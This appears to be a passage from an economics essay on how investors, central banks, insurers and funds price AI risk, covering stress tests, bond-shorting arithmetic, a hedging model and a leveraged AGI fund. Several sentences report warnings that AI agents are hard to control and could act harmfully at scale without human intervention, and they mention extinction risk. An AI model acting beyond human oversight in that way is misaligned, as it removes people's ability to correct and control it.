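The warnings also contained little new information. Anthropic's leaders had talked about catastrophic risk for years, so an efficient market would have reacted only to the resignation and to any change in how credible the warnings seemed. And investors may have found the estimate unconvincing.

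Joe Wiggins, who writes about investor behaviour, argues in *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* (2026) that people judge risks by the feelings they provoke, and that most people experience AI as a convenient tool. Even a high probability of something abstract then has little effect. If this is right, investors should react strongly to a long power cut or a large data breach caused by AI, even if the event is weak evidence about extinction. This could be tested, but investors who dismiss the risk for good reasons might also change their minds after such an event.

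Institutions' own documents are better evidence of how they treat AI risk than analysts' comments to journalists. These documents cover four risks: a fall in the value of AI companies, the disruption of other companies, operational failures such as cyberattacks, and catastrophe.

### Planning for AI to disappoint

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, has published a detailed stress test of AI. *Stress testing*, by the fund's manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, estimates how much the fund's holdings at the end of 2025 would lose in a bad scenario. The "AI correction" scenario begins when spending on AI fails to make businesses more productive. Investors then expect lower profits and demand a higher return for holding shares, while central banks cut interest rates.

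| | Value, billion kroner | Change | Gain or loss, billion kroner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 14,844 | −53% | −7,888 |
| Bonds | 5,655 | +10% | +582 |
| Property and other real assets | 853 | −16% | −133 |
| Whole fund | 21,286 | −35% | −7,439 |

This is a severe test. When the managers applied the price changes of the 2008 financial crisis to the same investments, shares lost 41% and the whole fund 30%. The estimated loss from an AI correction has risen from 18% in the previous year's test.

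But the fund tests only what happens if AI disappoints. If AI succeeded and investors expected explosive growth, the interest rate equation suggests that bond yields would rise and bonds would lose value. The fund's managers do model a 15% fall in bonds, but they attribute it to a government debt crisis. If bonds fell by that much and shares fell as far as in the AI correction, the fund would lose about 42%. Shares might fall less if AI succeeded, but the fund could no longer rely on bonds to cushion the loss.

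The managers also don't test a boom that ruins many of the companies they own. This may be partly because software shares only began to fall a few weeks after the date of the test. By September, Duncan Weldon writes in Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), investors were instead worried that AI shares were overpriced.

The fund invests mostly in listed markets. Its shares in nearly every large company protect it against some disruption, but not when the profits go to companies that have not yet listed.

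Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, manages the fund and knows how exposed the fund is to AI. Yet its 2026 letter to the finance ministry, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, advises against limiting the fund's holdings in any company, sector or country. Tighter limits on individual companies would have lowered returns since 1994. A limit on technology companies would also miss much of the exposure, because the share prices of companies in other sectors depend on AI too.

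Another reason the letter gives is that market weights reflect investors' overall assessment of each company's prospects. Relying on that assessment is sensible for one fund, but prices can't reflect a judgement about AI that nobody has made. If most large investors rely on the market's assessment, other investors have to do the research, and as Grossman and Stiglitz showed, they will do it only if it pays.

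Central banks also worry that AI could disappoint. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The European Central Bank's review that month also treated high AI valuations as a threat to stability, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

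### Planning for AI to break down

The Bank of England also pays close attention to operational failure. In its November report, the Bank notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, individually and in groups. AI safety researchers cite this difficulty as a possible cause of human extinction, but the Bank treats it as a source of cyber and operational risk.

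The Bank of England plans to include threats from the most advanced AI in its 2027 test of how financial firms would cope with a serious cyber incident (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)). It is also studying whether AI trading agents would "herd", all buying or selling at once. In April, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden described this work in a letter rejecting a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

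Some insurers have refused to cover AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, to add to policies that cover directors and professional services. These clauses are optional, and other insurers sell policies specifically for AI failures.

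An insurer may have good reason to exclude a risk even if the average loss is small. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $100 million, and almost never more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same AI model and can only suffer losses when it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $100 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, which few insurers could survive. An exclusion therefore shows that an insurer fears many simultaneous claims or can't estimate them, but it is little evidence of whether the insurer thinks AI is dangerous overall.

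Shareholders have mostly asked companies about present uses of AI. The votes below, from December 2023 to June 2024, were on proposals that the companies' boards opposed.

| Company | What the proposal requested | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation produced with AI | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
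| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Netflix, June 2024 | A report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 43% |

All four proposals failed, though support at Apple and Netflix was high for this kind of proposal. Institutions own most of the shares in these companies, so many of them must have wanted more information about AI. But none of the four votes was on extinction risk, so they don't show how institutions would have voted on it. Outside shareholders would also struggle to win such a vote at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders control most of the votes.

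### Catastrophe in the prospectus

Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Six weeks earlier, Semafor's business journalists had made up some risk factors for such a filing, including one about the collapse of civilisation (*How do you price the end of the world?*).

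The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before it went public (Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warns that its models could improve too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). According to the same article, the company presents selling shares as a step towards reducing the dangers.

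The length of the risk section is weak evidence of how large Anthropic thinks the risks are. American companies must describe the risks that matter to investors but do not have to estimate how likely they are. Shareholders can also sue over a risk that a company left out, so lawyers have good reason to include everything.

Investors can use the financial figures much more easily than the warning about humanity. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an amended filing in early November added text on AI safety along with third-quarter results. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the quarter and had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, which equals about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace. An analyst can calculate how fast revenue must grow to pay for these commitments, but has to assume a probability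 to estimate how the warning should affect the share price.

The next table compares the time covered by each kind of document and the risks outside its scope.

| Document | Time covered | Main AI risk considered | Left out or outside its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian fund's stress test | Short to medium term | Fall in valuations | Disruption, operational failure, catastrophe |
| Bank of England's report | No single period; the planned AI test is in 2027 | Fall in valuations, operational failure | Extinction, which is not a problem of financial stability |
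| Insurers' liability policies | Usually one year | Operational failure | Falls in valuations, disruption, extinction |
| Shareholder proposals of 2023–24 | Usually the next annual report | Misuse and effects on workers | Falls in valuations, extinction |
| Anthropic's filing | No period required | Operational failure, catastrophe | Disruption of other companies, which may benefit Anthropic |

### Carney's tragedy of the horizon

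Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, described a similar gap in a 2015 speech about climate change. He told insurers at Lloyd's of London that the worst damage would come after the period most financial decision-makers consider. Central banks look two or three years ahead when setting interest rates and about a decade ahead when overseeing financial stability. Today's decision-makers therefore have little direct incentive to prevent harm that later generations will suffer. Carney called this the "tragedy of the horizon".

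The comparison fits AI only partly. The decade in Hubinger's estimate is about as long as the horizon Carney gave for financial stability, so a central bank that took the estimate seriously would have no reason to leave the risk to its successors. The Norwegian stress tests cover a shorter period, up to five years according to the 2024 edition of Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*. But even five years would include the date the AI Futures Project gives for automated AI researchers, so a short horizon can't be the only reason for the omission.

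Carney proposed better disclosure so that investors could price climate risk early. A company can measure its carbon emissions, and a lender can look up which homes are likely to flood. Anthropic has already disclosed that its technology might threaten humanity, but investors have no comparable way to measure that risk.

The Norwegian fund has nevertheless tested a slow danger over a short period. In one scenario in its latest stress test, extreme weather destroys crops in two major food-producing regions at once, and the fund loses 20% of its value. Its managers could do the same for a catastrophe that people survive, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down payments and electricity in several countries for a month.

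### The institutions' defence

Institutions can reply that their duty is to the people whose money they manage. Suppose $100 will grow over ten years to $160 in AI shares and $140 in other shares, unless AI kills everyone first. A pension fund that moves $100 from AI shares to other shares leaves its members with $20 less if they survive and doesn't help them if they die. This holds whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%, so a trustee who believes Hubinger may still be right to keep the AI shares.

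That argument is strong for extinction but weaker for disasters with survivors, who would still need their pensions. It also covers only the choice of investments, and an institution could vote for stricter safety measures or press governments for them without selling any shares. The Norwegian fund is worth 21,286 billion kroner, so lowering its chance of total loss by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth about 2.1 billion kroner to it. But nobody knows which measures would reduce the risk by that much, and other investors would share the benefit without contributing.

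Another defence is that nobody has a usable probability of AI catastrophe, but a stress test doesn't need a precise one, because it estimates the loss if the event happens. Estimates of the probability rest on judgement, and experts disagree about them by very large factors. Wars and confiscations also lack reliable statistics, yet Norges Bank assigns probabilities to geopolitical scenarios and reviews them every quarter. The Norwegian managers say they do leave out some scenarios with catastrophic effects because they consider them too unlikely.

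In August 2026 the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, told an audience in Norway that the fund could disappear and that this was "not totally improbable" (European Pensions' *Norway’s GPFG could ‘disappear’ if market collapses*). The bank keeps the details of its geopolitical scenarios private, so the published tests may not show everything its staff consider.

The last defence is that no asset pays its owner after extinction, so there is nothing useful to buy. This explains why a fund might not trade on extinction risk, but it doesn't apply to disruption or faster growth, which would help some investments and hurt others. Omitting disruption and faster growth from the Norwegian stress test is therefore harder to justify than omitting extinction. It is also better evidence that a large investor may not have examined what would happen to its bonds and shares if AI succeeded.

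## Can an investor who expects AGI soon profit from it or hedge against it?

An investor who expects AGI soon, and thinks market prices don't reflect this, can bet on it in several ways, but some of these bets have their highest payoffs when money is least useful to the investor.

### Four trades

The interest rate argument suggests shorting long-term real bonds, because their prices fall when yields rise. The simplest case is a zero-coupon bond, which makes a single payment at the end. If the yield on the earlier 30-year bond rises from 2% to 4%, its price falls by about 45%, from 55 cents to 30 cents, and an investor who had shorted $100 of these bonds would gain $45. In the simple formula, the yield would rise this much if investors raised their estimate of the chance of AGI within thirty years from zero to 45%.

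A household could instead take out a long-term loan and spend the money now, expecting to be rich or dead when the debt falls due. It could also buy shares in AI companies and chipmakers, or options on them. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose a chipmaker's share trades at $100, and an option to buy it for $200 within two years costs $5. If the share reaches $300, the option pays $100, or twenty times its cost. If the share never passes $200, the buyer loses only the $5.

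The table assumes that courts enforce contracts wherever people survive, and that abundance reaches everyone.

| Trade | No AGI | Gradual growth | Sudden abundance | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell long real bonds short | Loses the holding costs, and more if yields fall | Gains if yields rise | Gains money that is worth little | Pays nothing |
| Borrow long and spend now | Leaves less to live on later | Repayments take a smaller part of income | Repayments hardly matter | Nobody repays the debt |
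| Buy AI and chip shares | Loses if prices assumed rapid progress | Gains if the companies keep their profits | Gains money that is worth little | Pays nothing |
| Buy distant options on those shares | Probably loses the whole stake | Gains only if shares rise far enough in time | Gains money that is worth little | Pays nothing |

Borrowing to spend is the only trade that benefits someone who correctly expects extinction, because the benefit comes first.

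### Why bet if money will not matter?

Some critics of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think interest rates could stay low even if well-informed investors expected AGI, because those investors would gain little from betting against bonds. A trader who holds the bet until AGI arrives will be either dead or so rich that the profit hardly matters. For the same reason, nobody would want to take over the bet just before AGI, so the trader can't count on selling it to someone better informed.

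To see how much this weakens the incentive, suppose a short sale gains $90 if AGI comes and loses $20 if it doesn't. A trader who values a dollar equally in both cases should take the bet if the chance of AGI is above 18%. But in the earlier example where AGI made people 11 times as rich, a dollar kept only 9% of its usual value. The $90 would then be worth about $8 to the trader, who should bet only if the chance of AGI is above 71%. If AGI causes extinction, the gain is worth nothing, so no probability of AGI would justify the bet.

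A believer might do better to spend more now, but this would hardly affect interest rates unless many people did it. A household with $3 million to spend over 50 years could spend $60,000 a year. If it earns no interest, has a γ of 1 and sees a 50% chance that the world will end in five years, its best plan is to spend about $109,000 a year for five years and, if it survives, $54,500 a year after that. If a million households did this, they would spend an extra $49 billion a year, less than 0.2% of the world's annual saving of more than $25 trillion.

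The household also gains surprisingly little from the new plan, about as much as it would from having 3% more to spend throughout its life. Many people who expect AGI soon might not bother to adopt the plan, especially if they had to borrow at a high interest rate.

The main reply is that a trader can profit before AGI arrives, when other people change their minds, as they did about software shares in February 2026. Someone who sells the 30-year bond at a yield of 2% and buys it back at 4% can spend the $45 profit straight away. The people trading at the new price may be ordinary savers whose expectations have changed, rather than investors betting on AGI.

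The trader is then betting that many savers will come to expect AGI, that they will do so early enough for the profit to be useful, and that they will respond by saving less. If savers instead fear for their jobs and save more, as in Caleb Maresca's later model, the trade loses money even though the trader was right about AGI. However, companies that borrow to build data centres can push yields up even if savers never think about AGI.

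This reply explains how the trade could still make money, but it also implies that bond prices are less informative. In most markets, a few well-informed traders can correct a price because they expect to profit when the truth comes out. Here they can profit only after other people are convinced, so the yield may reflect what savers in general believe more than what the best-informed investors know. Low yields would still be evidence that most savers don't expect AGI soon, but weaker evidence that those savers are right.

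### What waiting costs, and how much an investor can risk

Suppose a short position costs 1% a year to hold, and the investor keeps replacing the ageing bonds with new 30-year ones. If yields jump from 2% to 4% after ten years, the investor gains $45 for each $100 of bonds sold and keeps $35 after subtracting $10 in holding costs.

A fall in yields is a much greater danger than the holding cost. The US 30-year real yield fell from 2.16% in February 2010 to −0.44% in November 2021, which would have raised the price of a new 30-year zero-coupon bond from 52 cents to $1.14. An investor who shorted such bonds throughout that period would have lost more than the original value of the position.

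Investors therefore have to limit the size of the bet. A standard rule, the Kelly criterion, gives the fraction of wealth that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. It is roughly

fraction = expected extra return / variance of the return.

Suppose an investor who expects AGI soon sees a 10% chance each year that long-term yields will jump by two percentage points. Shorting bonds should then earn about 3.5% a year on average after the holding cost. If the return has a standard deviation of 28%, the fraction of wealth to bet is 0.035/0.28², or about 45%. A household with $200,000 would short $90,000 of bonds and gain about $40,000 from the jump, which is useful but not life-changing. A $10 billion hedge fund would short $4.5 billion, less than the US government's deficit for one day. A few such funds could not keep long-term yields far from the level other investors would set.

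Most households can't easily short bonds, but they can take out a mortgage. Suppose a family borrows $300,000 for thirty years at 7%. If AGI arrives after ten years, the family will have paid about $240,000 and will still owe $257,000. It avoids much of the debt, but only after ten years of payments. An ordinary mortgage is also partly a bet on inflation, because its payments don't rise with prices.

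Buying options avoids the risk of unlimited losses, but exchanges rarely list options that last more than about three years. An investor who wants ten years of cover would have to buy the two-year chip option five times in a row, which costs $25 if the option's price stays at $5. Even if the investor picks the right decade, the options may expire before the share price rises far enough.

### Buying AI shares as insurance

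AI shares may be worth buying even for someone who dreads AGI. A worker whose job AI could replace might hold them as insurance, because the shares should rise when wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and specified the model, and AI agents produced most of the rest of the paper.

The model divides the economy's total consumption between a typical household, which sets the prices of listed shares, and AI owners. The owners also hold stakes that the household can't buy, such as founders' shares and shares in companies that have not yet listed. As in the research on displacement risk, some of the future winners may not exist yet.

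In Chen's model, a "singularity", a sudden jump in AI productivity, occurs with probability p each year. In the main example, it raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much as before. With risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 1/0.75⁴ ≈ 3.2 times as much to the household as it was before the singularity.

Listed AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the jump and 32% after it. Total dividends also rise by 50%, so AI dividends become 3.2 times as large and other companies' dividends only 1.2 times as large. AI shares therefore pay much more when the household most needs money.

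Chen measures how expensive shares are by the ratio of price to yearly dividend. If there were no chance of a singularity, the ratio would be about 9.5 for both kinds of share. The table shows how the ratios change as that chance rises.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
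| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Fear of losing one's livelihood to AI raises the price of AI shares, because the shares serve as insurance against that loss. Fear of extinction lowers the price, because no one would be alive to use the payout. If both fears grew at once, the price might barely change.

The result depends on the household's loss. If the household kept its full share of consumption, with the same technology and dividends, the jump would make it 50% richer and an extra dollar would be worth only a fifth as much to it as before. By Chen's formula, a 1% yearly chance of the jump would then put the ratio at about 9.1 for AI shares and 8.8 for others.

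High AI valuations are therefore not simply a sign of optimism. In the model, much of the gap between the ratios of 26.5 and 13.3 comes from the insurance that AI shares provide. Investors initially expect AI dividends to grow only about two percentage points a year faster than others, because they see a 1% chance that AI dividends rise by 220% and other dividends by 20%. An analyst who assumed that investors discount both kinds of share at the same rate would infer an expected difference of almost four points. Nobody in the model expects AI to be good for the typical household.

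Incomplete markets limit the household's insurance because it cannot buy the founders' or unlisted stakes. If it could, its share of the gains would offset its loss, and most of the extra value of AI shares would disappear. In reality, few workers could afford enough listed shares to protect themselves fully. Someone who stands to lose $15,000 a year for twenty years needs about $300,000. If AI shares rose as much as their dividends do in the model, that person would have to own about $136,000 of them beforehand.

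Government transfers could replace some of the missing insurance. In a more extreme example, total consumption rises tenfold but the household's consumption halves. If the government taxed AI owners at 30% and wasted 27% of the revenue, the household would end up with 3.5 times its original consumption. A credible promise of such transfers should lower AI share prices, because people would have less reason to buy them as insurance.

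Chen also suggests that people who can't insure themselves may want to block AI even when it would probably benefit them. He says in the preface that the formal statement of this result is wrong as written, though it holds if one leaves out extinction.

The main weakness is the evidence. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but by the paper's own account, faster earnings growth explains part of this. Share prices in 2026 give mixed support. In late July, many AI shares fell by more than 30% while software shares such as Salesforce and Intuit rose by about as much, according to The Free Press. AI shares would have been good insurance for someone who depended on the software industry. But on 5 November, bad news for data centres lowered share prices in every sector, and Nvidia fell about twice as far as the S&P 500. Investors normally pay less for a share that falls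 hardest when everything else is falling.

Wachter and Wachter reach nearly the opposite conclusion about risk, because in their model people are rich when AI shares pay most. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether the investors who set prices expect to gain or lose from AI. Chen shows only that the insurance motive could be large.

### The rise and fall of Situational Awareness

The best-known fund built on short AGI timelines is Situational Awareness, run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. His 2024 essay of the same name predicted rapid progress in AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought it made a case that the world hadn't come close to "pricing in" what was about to happen.

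The fund mostly bet on companies that AI developers would need. Filings in early 2026 showed that its largest holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it had new or larger stakes in CoreWeave and the cryptocurrency miner Cipher Mining. Such filings leave out short positions and foreign investments (Fortune, 2026). The fund was also shorting software companies, according to The Free Press.

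*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports that the Situational Awareness fund returned 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% in the first half of 2026. The fund then lost 65% after fees between July and September, though it was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September (Hedgeweek, *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*). On these figures, $100 invested at the start of April 2025 grew to about $1,870 by the end of June 2026 and fell to about $650 over the next three months, while $100 invested at the end of June 2026 fell to $35 over the same three months.

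The fund nearly collapsed when AI shares fell because it had invested with borrowed money. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When the shares it held fell in July, banks demanded more collateral, so it had to sell, which lowered prices further. Rival traders worked out what it owned and bet against the same shares. The fund finally sold most of its listed shares to the investment firm Citadel for more than 10% below their market value.

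A fund with $3 of debt for each $1 of capital owns $4 of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out its capital. Situational Awareness survived a larger fall in many of its shares, so it probably hadn't borrowed that heavily against everything it owned. It lost roughly $35 billion, according to The Free Press, but it kept its stake in the unlisted Anthropic and had about $10 billion left.

Many early investors could not withdraw their money until September at the earliest, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, so client withdrawals were not the immediate problem. But restricting withdrawals doesn't protect a fund if its lenders demand repayment.

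The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". But even by the Kelly criterion, a fund would need extraordinary confidence to borrow enough to hold four times its capital in AI shares. If those shares have a standard deviation of 50% a year, the fund would have to expect them to beat its cost of borrowing by 100% a year (4 × 0.5²). An expected advantage of 20% a year would justify investing only 80% of its capital, with no borrowing.

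The losses didn't change Aschenbrenner's forecasts. In a letter dated 24 November, he told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and most of today's companies to lose their value on the way (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028*). The fund had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling, but Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* had reported a few days earlier that Aschenbrenner had been discussing new loans with banks.

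### Why the fund's returns prove little

The fund's returns swung so much that they are weak evidence about its skill. The Free Press reports a gain of 270% for the first five months of 2026, so the fund must have gained about 46% in June, just before losing 67% in July. If its yearly returns had a standard deviation of 100 percentage points and its true advantage over other funds were 20 points a year, it would take about a hundred years of results to distinguish that advantage from luck at the usual 5% level.

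Press coverage adds to the problem. If many people start funds with concentrated bets, a few will earn enormous returns even if none has any skill, and journalists will write about those few. At the end of June, the same record would have looked like proof that markets had underestimated AI, but a month later it looked more like a warning about debt.

Even a long record of high returns would not show that markets underestimate AGI, because the fund's known bets were on shares of companies that sell chips, electricity and computing power. Those companies can do well even if AI never transforms the economy. The fund's early gains are some evidence that investors underestimated demand for data centres, but they don't show whether the bet on rising real yields would be profitable or what a share will be worth to its owner after AGI.

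### When patience does not help

An investor with no lenders and no impatient clients could have kept the same shares through July. A longer horizon would remove the pressure to sell, but it wouldn't make a bet on human extinction pay off. A university endowment that planned for the next thousand years, never needed to sell and paid nothing to hold a position still couldn't collect on that bet, because there would be no university to receive the money and nothing to buy with it.

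If prices leave out extinction risk because betting on it has no useful payoff, the problem differs from short-termism and would need a different remedy. Giving fund managers ten-year contracts should help correct prices that are wrong because managers can't wait for a trade to pay off, but it wouldn't make a bet on extinction worth placing.

The two explanations also differ in what should happen as AGI gets closer. A pricing error caused by the cost of waiting should shrink. But if traders hold back because they expect money to be useless soon, they should become less willing to bet, since a profit made a month before AGI leaves only a month to spend it. Bond yields could then stay low until just before AGI arrives, unless savers in general became convinced it was coming and began to spend.
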